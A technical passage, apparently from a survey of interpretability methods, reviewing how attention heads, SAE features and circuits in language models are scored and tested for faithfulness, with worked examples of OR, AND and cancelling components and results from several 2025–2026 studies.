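RSA can also score single heads by how closely they resemble an outside target. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested whether heads that resemble human brain activity matter more for a task. The task is to complete an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. Human participants had solved such puzzles with icons while researchers recorded their eye movements and their brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG). The language models received the puzzles as words or symbols, after three solved examples.

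There were eight patterns, so the EEG data gave one 8 × 8 table of dissimilarities, averaged over the participants. It compares the electrical signals at the front of the head in the 600 milliseconds after a participant's gaze settled on an item. Pinier and colleagues gave every attention head three scores:

- **EEG score.** This is the RSA correlation between the head's own 8 × 8 table and the EEG table.
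- **Pattern score.** This is the RSA correlation between the similarities of the head's outputs on 1,200 prompts and a table that marks which prompts share a pattern. The prompts used English words, German words or symbols, and two answer formats, so a high score requires similar outputs for the same pattern in different forms.
- **Patching score.** This is the score that identifies function vector heads, measured here on prompts whose pattern the researchers had scrambled. For most models, they estimated it by attribution patching.

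The 17 models tested had 3 to 72 billion parameters and included Llama and Qwen models. The rank correlation between the EEG and patching scores averaged 0.017 and was never above 0.077. The correlation between the EEG and pattern scores averaged 0.10 and ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in all the Llama models and negative in the instruction-tuned Qwen models.

They then zeroed more and more heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and compared the accuracy with that after zeroing the same number of random heads. The table shows the largest average loss beyond that from random removal. The last two rows rank heads by their attention, either to repeated items or to the novel item, such as the B in AAABAAA.

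| Ranking | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Pattern score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| EEG score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated items | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Attention to the novel item | 0.3 points at most | – |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores (about 2.4% of the total) lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Removing heads chosen by EEG score lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads.

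Some of the patching score's lead is unsurprising, because the score measures how much a head helps produce the right answer on the same kind of puzzle. Comparing the other two scores is more informative, because both use RSA. Heads that resemble the abstract pattern mattered more than heads that resemble the EEG data, so the usefulness of RSA depends on what the heads are compared with.

Brain resemblance was related to performance. In 15 of the 17 models, removing heads in order of their EEG ranking did more damage than removing them at random, over the first 30% of heads removed. Noise among the many unimportant heads could also hide some agreement about the few that matter, as with Jain and Wallace's correlations. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, attribution patching and exact patching shared 95% of their top 20 heads, but their overall rank correlation was only 0.60.

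The EEG table is also a limited target because it has only 28 values, which aren't independent and come from one group of electrodes. Other heads might match a cleaner recording or a different brain region, so these results don't rule out a closer link between a head's resemblance to the brain and its importance.

The results for heads that attend to the novel item are more surprising. After removing 30% of the heads in this order, the models were on average 14 points more accurate than after removing random heads. In every model, these heads' attention to items correlated positively with how people looked at them (0.37 on average). In five of the eight patterns, however, the novel item was also the right answer, so it is unclear whether people looked at it because it was different or because it was the answer.

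The location of these heads may explain part of the result, because the random heads did not come from the same layers. In another experiment on Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues removed 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers as 130 repetition heads. Accuracy fell by 15 points without the novelty heads and by 5.5 points without the repetition heads. Yet removing the 800 highest-ranked novelty heads from the whole model had lowered accuracy by only 8 points. Some novelty heads in the middle layers may therefore matter, or zeroing them may itself cause damage.

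Removing the repetition heads also showed that a model can keep a representation intact and still perform worse. After the researchers removed all 130 of them, a classifier still identified the pattern correctly every time from the outputs of later heads, although the model's accuracy had fallen. RSA on those later heads would not have revealed the damage, since their average similarity across answer formats rose slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427.

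### Matching learned features by direction

A single component's output can carry many pieces of information at once, and RSA and CKA compress them all into one number. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) separates them by expressing an activation x as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ.

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and zᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. The SAE's encoder computes the zᵢ, almost all of which are zero for any one token. Researchers train the SAE to reconstruct activations, then try to interpret each feature from the texts that activate it.

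Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so they need a way to tell which features in one layer are related to those in the next. Since every layer writes to the same residual stream, the decoder directions share the same coordinates, and a simple method is to match features whose directions have a high cosine similarity. This method needs only the SAEs' weights, so researchers don't have to run the model. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, which it takes from a 2025 paper by Laptev and colleagues.

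Droste and colleagues tested cosine matching on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They used three SAEs, each with 33,024 features:

- state features (s), from the stream before the layer;
- update features (u), from the output of the layer's MLP block;
- target features (t), from the stream after the layer.

They ran the model on 20 million tokens and looked for triples in which s and u together predicted a target t. A triple scored highly if t was more active when s and u were both present than their separate relationships with t would suggest. After filtering, 262,735 triples remained.

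The researchers then tested each triple by intervention. On tokens where s and u were both active, they removed u's contribution from the MLP block's output and ran the target SAE's encoder again. The effect is

(average activation of t before − average activation of t after) / standard deviation of t.

They counted an effect as strong if it was at least 2 in either direction. Of the 262,735 triples, 38,125 (14.5%) met this standard.

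In 88.0% of the strong triples, the cosines between s and t and between u and t were both below 0.7. In 62.1%, both were below 0.4. Cosine matching at either threshold would therefore miss most of the strong effects.

Of the 3,211 triples in which the cosine between u and t was at least 0.7, 2,254 (70.2%) had a strong effect. That is nearly five times the overall rate, but those 2,254 are only 6% of all the triples with a strong effect. A high cosine between an update and its target is good evidence of a causal link, but a low cosine is poor evidence against one.

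The first-order formula helps to explain both results. Removing u changes the stream by zᵤdᵤ. If the target's encoder reads along the target's own decoder direction, and all directions have length 1, then the target's input changes by

zᵤ × cos(dᵤ, dₜ).

In this case the cosine supplies the missing g, because the outcome is the activation of a feature whose direction is known. But the cosine doesn't account for how active u is. An update feature with an activation of 3 and a cosine of 0.9 changes the target's input by 2.7, while one with an activation of 20 and a cosine of 0.2 changes it by 4.

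Droste and colleagues emphasise another explanation, that two features can each have a low cosine with the target but together push the residual stream into the region where the target becomes active. In a smaller experiment, removing the state feature strongly changed the update feature in 91.9% of 4,096 highly ranked pairs, so state features do influence update features. But the main test removed only the update feature, and only on tokens where the state feature was present. Without a comparison on tokens where the state feature was absent, it doesn't show how many of the strong effects required both features.

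The figures also count triples, so the percentages for distinct links could be different. One update feature with a strong effect on one target can appear in many triples, each with a different state feature. The cosine between s and t would be more useful for finding features that persist from one layer to the next, which removing an update doesn't test.

In a second test, Droste and colleagues examined layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B. They found 231,198 triples but tested only the 30,000 with the highest scores.

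| | Pythia-160M | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

Cosine matching did much better in Gemma. The 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between u and t included 68.2% of the strong effects. If these came from the same 231,198 triples, a random selection of that size would include about 13%. Ranking by the cosine between s and t found 13.8%, hardly more than that. But the researchers tested only the highest-scoring triples, so the results don't show how many of all Gemma's strong effects cosine matching would find. The two experiments also differ in the model, the layer and the SAEs, so the reason for the better result is unclear.

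In both models, a strong effect means a large change in another feature, not in the model's output. A target feature can change by several standard deviations without affecting the next word if later components don't use it. Testing causal importance for a task would require another intervention, this time measuring the change in the model's answer.

### Cosine and inner product for a single feature

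*Size Doesn't Matter* reports a result that seems to favour cosine more strongly. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, tested which of two scores better predicts the effect of removing a feature. For a stream vector x and a feature direction d of length 1, the scores are

inner product = x · d, and cosine = (x · d) / ‖x‖.

Standard SAE encoders use an inner product, so a token with a long vector can activate a feature strongly even if it points only slightly in the feature's direction.

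For each feature, the researchers removed the part of x along d and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. They repeated this on many tokens and checked which score correlated more strongly with the divergence. In Qwen3-8B, cosine had the stronger correlation for about 44% of features at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27.

Cosine similarity can measure a feature's causal importance better than the inner product because later components normalise the stream before using it. Suppose one token's stream has a length of 100 and an inner product of 10 with the feature direction d, while another's has a length of 20 and an inner product of 6. After both streams are scaled to length 1, deleting the feature removes a component of length 0.1 from the first and 0.3 from the second, which are their cosine similarities with d. Swapping the directions of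 two random tokens' streams also changed the model's predictions 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping their lengths, depending on the layer.

The test is somewhat biased against cosine, since the size of the part removed is exactly the inner product. But much of cosine's advantage comes from comparing tokens whose representations have very different lengths. Among tokens with representations of similar length, cosine had the stronger correlation for only 40–70% of features. It also did no better than chance in the deep layers of three models that use a different normalisation, which subtracts the average of the coordinates as well as rescaling them. Even where cosine had the stronger correlation, that correlation may have been weak.

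Naihin and Stambler trained SAEs whose encoders learn how much to depend on an activation's length. The score for a feature is proportional to ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, w), where x is the activation, w is the encoder's direction for the feature and a is learned. The score depends only on the cosine when a = 0 and is proportional to the inner product when a = 1. When all features shared one value of a, training at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B set it to about 0.26. A version with a separate value for each feature reconstructed activations as well as a standard SAE. Its best single feature for each labelled concept, such as a text's language, identified the concept with 81.3% accuracy on average, compared with 66.7% for the standard SAE, though the standard SAE was better at detecting sentiment.

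This result doesn't conflict with that of Droste and colleagues, because the two studies use cosine for different purposes. Droste and colleagues compare the directions of two features to find out whether one affects the other. Naihin and Stambler compare one feature's direction with the stream at different tokens to find out where removing that feature matters most. A score can rank tokens well for one feature and still be poor at finding links between features or ranking features by importance.

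## Why high-scoring parts may not form a faithful circuit

Even if a score perfectly predicted the effect of ablating each component on its own, a circuit of the highest-scoring components could still be unfaithful. A faithfulness test ablates all the other components at once, and the joint effect of many ablations can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

### Backups, joint requirements and cancellation

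Suppose two components, A and B, each write 1 to the same coordinate of the residual stream, so their sum s is 2. On the counterfactual input, both write 0. A later component reads s and computes the output in one of three ways:

- **OR:** min(s, 1). Either component is enough, so each is a backup for the other.
- **AND:** max(s − 1, 0). The output needs both components.
- **Adding:** s/2. Each component supplies half of the output.

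In a fourth case, cancelling, A writes 3, B writes −3 and a third component, C, writes 1. The output is their sum. In all four cases, the output is 1 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual. The table shows A's result on each test. The last column is A's share under information flow routes (IFR), which measures how close each component's output is to the sum.

| Case | Drop when A is removed | Drop when A and B are removed | Rise when A is restored | IFR share of A |
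|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Adding | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Cancelling | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0% |

IFR gives A the same share in the first three cases because A, B and their sum are the same vectors each time, and only the component that reads them differs. Removal and restoration scores distinguish the cases, but each can be zero for components that matter. A researcher who keeps only components with a non-zero removal score would discard both A and B in the OR case and get a faithfulness of 0. The same would happen with restoration scores in the AND case.

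*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes circuits as combinations of OR, AND and ADDER gates. It argues that most existing methods can't fully recover OR gates because they rely on removal. It also proves that the smallest faithful circuit contains every edge of each AND and ADDER gate but only one edge of each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit, whose removal destroys the behaviour, contains every edge of each OR and ADDER gate but only one edge of each AND gate. Researchers who look for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore tend to miss the backup edges in OR gates.

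Cancellation between A and B causes a different problem. Removing C lowers the output by only 1, the smallest effect of the three components. But a circuit of C alone gives the right output and has a faithfulness of 1, while A and C together give 4, and B and C give −2. IFR assigns C a share of 100%, so in this case ranking by similarity happens to give the circuit with perfect faithfulness.

The OR case may also help explain why EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) finds more faithful circuits than plain EAP, even though its estimates of single ablations aren't consistently more accurate. The output is flat at s = 2, so EAP gives each component a score of 0, while EAP-IG with five blends gives each 0.4. The score of 0.4 is a worse estimate of the effect of removing one component, but it keeps both from being discarded.

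Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging two gradients, one from each input. A and B then each score 0.5 in both the OR and the AND case, because one gradient reflects the effect of removing a part and the other reflects the effect of restoring it. EAP-IG beat this simpler method on only one of the six tasks they tested.

### Overlap with a known circuit

Researchers often judge a new method by how many components its circuits share with a circuit that others found by hand. This overlap is also a similarity measure, but between two sets of components rather than two vectors. It is convenient because it doesn't require running the circuit, but it can't replace a faithfulness test. In the OR case, a circuit of A alone and a circuit of B alone have no overlap, yet both are perfectly faithful. In the AND case, A alone contains half of the correct circuit but has a faithfulness of 0.

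EAP does well by this measure. Its circuits include most of the nodes in the known circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and the greater-than task. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG does about as well on IOI and better on greater-than. But when they ran the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the known IOI nodes, its faithfulness was 0. The equivalent circuit for greater-than had a faithfulness of 0.51.

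The two methods' circuits also differed in faithfulness by an amount that depended on the task:

| Task in GPT-2 small | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| IOI | EAP and EAP-IG both level off near 0.6, while exact patching soon passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias ("The nurse said that") | Both exceed 0.8, but trail exact patching in circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Greater-than | EAP is about 0.1 below EAP-IG in small circuits |
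| Capital and country ("Tirana, the capital of") | EAP is at least 0.2 below EAP-IG at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | EAP stays at 0 until 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG does much better |
| Word categories ("diamonds, and other") | EAP is far below EAP-IG, and only about halfway to full faithfulness at 2,000 edges |

Subject-verb agreement is the clearest example of how overlap can mislead. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit shared more nodes and edges with the exact patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but it was far less faithful. EAP's circuit still lacked the essential edge to the first MLP block, and overlap measures give that edge the same weight as any other.

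Hanna and colleagues also tested whether overlap between two tasks' circuits shows that a model uses the same mechanism for both. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran it on the other tasks. They measured overlap as the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in either.

Across pairs of tasks, this overlap had a correlation of 0.86 with faithfulness. But much of that correlation comes from easy cases, since circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks. Moderate overlap was a much weaker guide to faithfulness. For example, the circuits for word categories and capitals had an overlap of 0.58. The word-category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on word categories.

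No symmetric measure, such as overlap, can predict both results, because it gives the same value in either direction. Hanna and colleagues therefore tried measuring the share of one circuit's nodes that the other contains, which can differ by direction. This measure correctly showed that the large word-category circuit covers many others, but it overestimated the similarity of other pairs. They suggest weighting each edge by its importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores with their circuits.

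### Choosing heads together

If scoring components separately misses their interactions, one solution is to choose them all at once. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the output of every attention head by a gate between 0 and 1. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the gates by gradient descent to make the model predict the correct text as well as possible.

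A gate may stay open only because its head makes no difference. To detect this, they take the fitted gates and train them twice more, once with slight pressure to open and once with slight pressure to close. They then classify each head:

- A facilitating head stays open despite the pressure to close.
- An interfering head stays closed despite the pressure to open.
- An irrelevant head follows the pressure both times.

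In the AND case, both gates should stay open. In the OR case, the pressure to close gates can shut off A or B but not both, and which one stays open may depend on where training started. Heads that facilitate a task in some runs but not in others may therefore be backups.

Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure from ten random starting points for each of four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three kinds of task. The table shows the range across the models.

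| Task | Heads that facilitate in every run | Heads that facilitate in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

They conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task and overlap little. On syntax, about 26% of heads had a facilitating score of at least 0.5 in a given run, but hardly any did in all ten runs. The selection wasn't arbitrary, though, because picking 26% of heads at random in each run would have included about 95% of them at least once, and fewer did appear. For mathematics, the model relied on a larger group of heads that it could not replace.

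A head's role also depended on which other heads were active. On syntax, 51–59% of heads interfered in at least one run. Together with the figures in the table, this means that at least 19–29% of heads in each model facilitated in one run and interfered in another, or occasionally did both in the same run, so no single importance score can describe them.

Heads that mattered when patched alone usually appeared in at least one of these sets. Nam and colleagues used patching to find function vector heads, whose outputs encode a task, in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They then compared each head's highest facilitating score over ten runs and found that function vector heads scored significantly higher than other heads. The highest score matters because a head can look irrelevant in one run if another set of heads does the same job.

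They also trained gates to preserve either learning from examples or instruction following while disabling the other. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth, turning singular words into plurals. Gates meant to preserve learning from examples lowered accuracy with examples from 98% to 92% and accuracy with written instructions from 98% to 0%. Gates meant to preserve instruction following eliminated learning from examples, but they also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. The two abilities may therefore share some heads.

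This evidence has limits. Closing a gate is a form of zero ablation, so a gate may stay open only because setting the head's output to zero disrupts the model. Some of the variation between runs may also come from imperfect training of the gates. And since the gates are trained to predict the correct text rather than to match the full model's predictions, the remaining heads can predict it better than the full model does.

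### Gradients that allow for interactions

Gates take many runs of the model to train. Edin and colleagues instead change how EAP computes its gradients, so that the scores better reflect the effect of removing several parts together. They call the method Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM).

One change deals with an OR gate inside attention, where either of two inputs is enough to keep the output high. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.49 to each of two mentions of "Mary" and 0.02 to another word. If each mention supplies a value of 1 and the other word supplies 0, the head outputs 0.98. Blocking attention to one mention before the softmax moves nearly all of its weight to the other mention, so the output falls only to 0.96. Blocking both mentions lowers it to 0.

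Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient nearly vanishes in such cases. For an attention score aⱼ, it is

sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where s is an attention weight and g is how fast the output rises with that weight. The two mentions have the same g, so the terms that compare them are zero. What remains here is 0.49 × 0.02 × 1, or about 0.01.

They compare this to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner. Stopping only one wouldn't save him, so testing them separately suggests that neither caused his death. To correct for this, they recompute the attention weights with a softmax temperature of 2, but only when calculating gradients. This makes the weights more even, which at least doubles the gradient in the example. In real models, they found this kind of compensation in every input, an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset.

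Another change in GIM corrects for multiplication, which behaves like an AND gate. Suppose a query is 4x, a key is 5x and x is 3. Their product is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting x to zero removes all of it. But the gradient method estimates a drop of 3 × (4 × 15 + 5 × 12) = 360, because it counts the effects through the query and the key separately. GIM halves the gradient, which brings the estimate back to 180. It also treats the layer normalisation factor as fixed, so that rescaling doesn't hide part of a component's effect.

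On the MIB benchmark, GIM had an average circuit performance ratio (CPR) of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG with blended inputs, and it scored higher in all 11 combinations of task and model. A CPR above 2 means that the circuits recovered, on average, more than twice the gap between an empty circuit and the full model. But the two methods did about equally well on circuit-model distance (CMD), which penalises circuits for outperforming the model. GIM is therefore better at finding edges that support the right answer, but not at reproducing the model's behaviour. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM distinguishes supporting edges from opposing ones more accurately.

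The softmax change may also contribute less than either the halving or the fixed normalisation. One test scored input words instead of edges, then measured how much removing the highest-scoring words affected the prediction. For Llama-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.69. It scored 0.68 without the softmax change, 0.45 without the halving and 0.36 without the fixed normalisation.

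Estimating joint effects isn't always appropriate either. If an intervention would change only one attention score, that score's separate effect is the right one to measure. GIM assumes that all interacting scores change together, but Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false for some inputs and interventions.

### Transferring a circuit from a smaller model

Finding a circuit in a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers might look for one in a smaller model and then match its components to those of the larger one. They could simply assume that components at the same relative depth have the same role. A layer halfway through the small model would then correspond to the layers halfway through the large one.

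Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, compare this rule with a mapping they trained for faithfulness. They start with a score for every head and MLP block in the small model. A matrix W converts these into scores for the large model's components, and each score determines how much of that component's original activation they restore in a counterfactual run. They adjust W to match the large model's predictions to those of an ordinary run while restoring as little activation as possible.

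The table shows the CPR of the resulting circuits, with Llama-3 1B as the small model and Llama-3 3B as the large one. For the trained mapping, each result is for a task left out of training.

| Task | Relative depth | Trained mapping | Direct attribution in the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multiple choice | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Addition | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
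| ARC, easy | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| ARC, harder | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Matching by depth and a random mapping both scored 0.25 on every task. The trained mapping did better on all six tasks. It reached 0.54 on the easy ARC questions when Shao and colleagues trained it on the harder ones, but only 0.29 when they trained and tested it on addition.

Training for faithfulness was important to the result. Shao and colleagues also trained a mapping to reproduce the scores that direct attribution gives the large model's components. This mapping's average CPR was 0.31 to 0.33, compared with 0.38 to 0.45 for the mapping trained for faithfulness.

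They also shuffled the small model's scores before applying the trained mapping. This lowered the CPR to between 0.25 and 0.28 on four tasks, but it remained at 0.34 on addition and 0.40 on the easy ARC questions. On those last two tasks, part of the mapping's success came from what it had learned about the large model, regardless of the small model's circuit.

The depth rule matches whole layers and ignores what their components do, so its failure in this comparison doesn't show that matching heads by their activations would also fail. The trained mapping is far from reliable. Circuits that were perfectly faithful at every size would score 1, and direct attribution is a weak standard for comparison in the 3-billion-parameter model.

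In larger models and the Qwen family, direct attribution works much better than the mapping. On multiple choice in Llama-3 8B, the best circuits transferred from the 1-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter models scored 0.51 and 0.46, against 1.02 for direct attribution. In Qwen-2.5, the best transferred circuits scored 0.30 to 0.37, against 1.07 to 1.13 for direct attribution.

### Can a faithful circuit still be wrong?

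Faithfulness is the goal of all these methods, but a perfectly faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model does. In the cancelling case, a circuit of C alone outputs 1, the same as the full model. It omits A and B, although removing only A from the full model would change the output from 1 to −2.

A serious objection to small circuits with high scores is that the effects of the ablated components may happen to cancel. In a large model, a method can choose among an enormous number of sets of components to ablate, so a search for the smallest circuit that keeps the right answer may find such a set. Standard faithfulness tests won't reveal the cancellation, because they fully ablate all of those components at once.

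One response is to ablate the excluded components by varying amounts. Suppose a researcher keeps C intact and multiplies the outputs of A and B by p and q, each between 0 and 1. The output is

1 + 3p − 3q.

The output is 1 both in the standard test, which sets p and q to 0, and in an ordinary run, which sets them to 1. But if the researcher picks p and q at random, the output differs from 1 by more than 0.5 about 69% of the time. An adversary trying to do the most damage would set p to 0 and q to 1, which lowers the output to −2. The random and adversarial tests each show that the circuit can't leave out A and B.

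*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses random partial ablations to break a model's weights into simpler pieces. A piece is unimportant for an input only if ablating it by any amount, in any combination with other unimportant pieces, leaves the output unchanged. Since it isn't possible to test every combination, the pieces are trained on random combinations. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models.

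Random ablations can miss cancellation among many small effects. Suppose C writes 1, and in each of 50 other pairs of components, one writes 0.1 and the other writes −0.1. Random partial ablations typically move the output by about 0.3, because most of the changes offset one another. An adversarial ablation that removes all the positive components but none of the negative ones lowers the output by 5.

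Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues therefore added adversarial ablations to the training in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They used gradient ascent to find the most damaging partial ablations of supposedly unimportant pieces, then trained the pieces to withstand them. Under this stricter standard, two pieces both count as important if ablating either one alone does damage, even if ablating both is harmless because they cancel.

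When the method was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 pieces remained in use after training, and an average of 205 mattered at each token position. The full model had a prediction loss of 2.71 (lower is better). Random partial ablation of the unimportant pieces raised it to 2.84, and removing all of them completely raised it to 2.94. These increases are larger than they look, because the original model had reached 2.84 after about 27% of its training.

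Adversarial ablation changed the model's predictions more the longer the search ran. The table shows the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, where 0 means no change.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The pieces that the method judged unimportant therefore still affect the output in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and clearly not robust to 160 or more. But they don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable. As the example with 50 pairs shows, a strong enough adversary can add up many tiny effects that would rarely coincide in practice, and could make even a good account of the model fail. They limit this partly by making the adversary use the same choices for all 128 texts in a batch, so that it can't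 tailor them to each text.

These experiments ablate pieces of weight matrices, but researchers could test a circuit of heads or edges similarly by mixing each excluded activation with its counterfactual value in varying proportions. The test would detect the cancelling case but not backups. In the OR case, a circuit of A alone keeps the output at 1 however much of B remains, and so does a circuit of B alone. A researcher still needs a test of completeness to discover that the model contains both.
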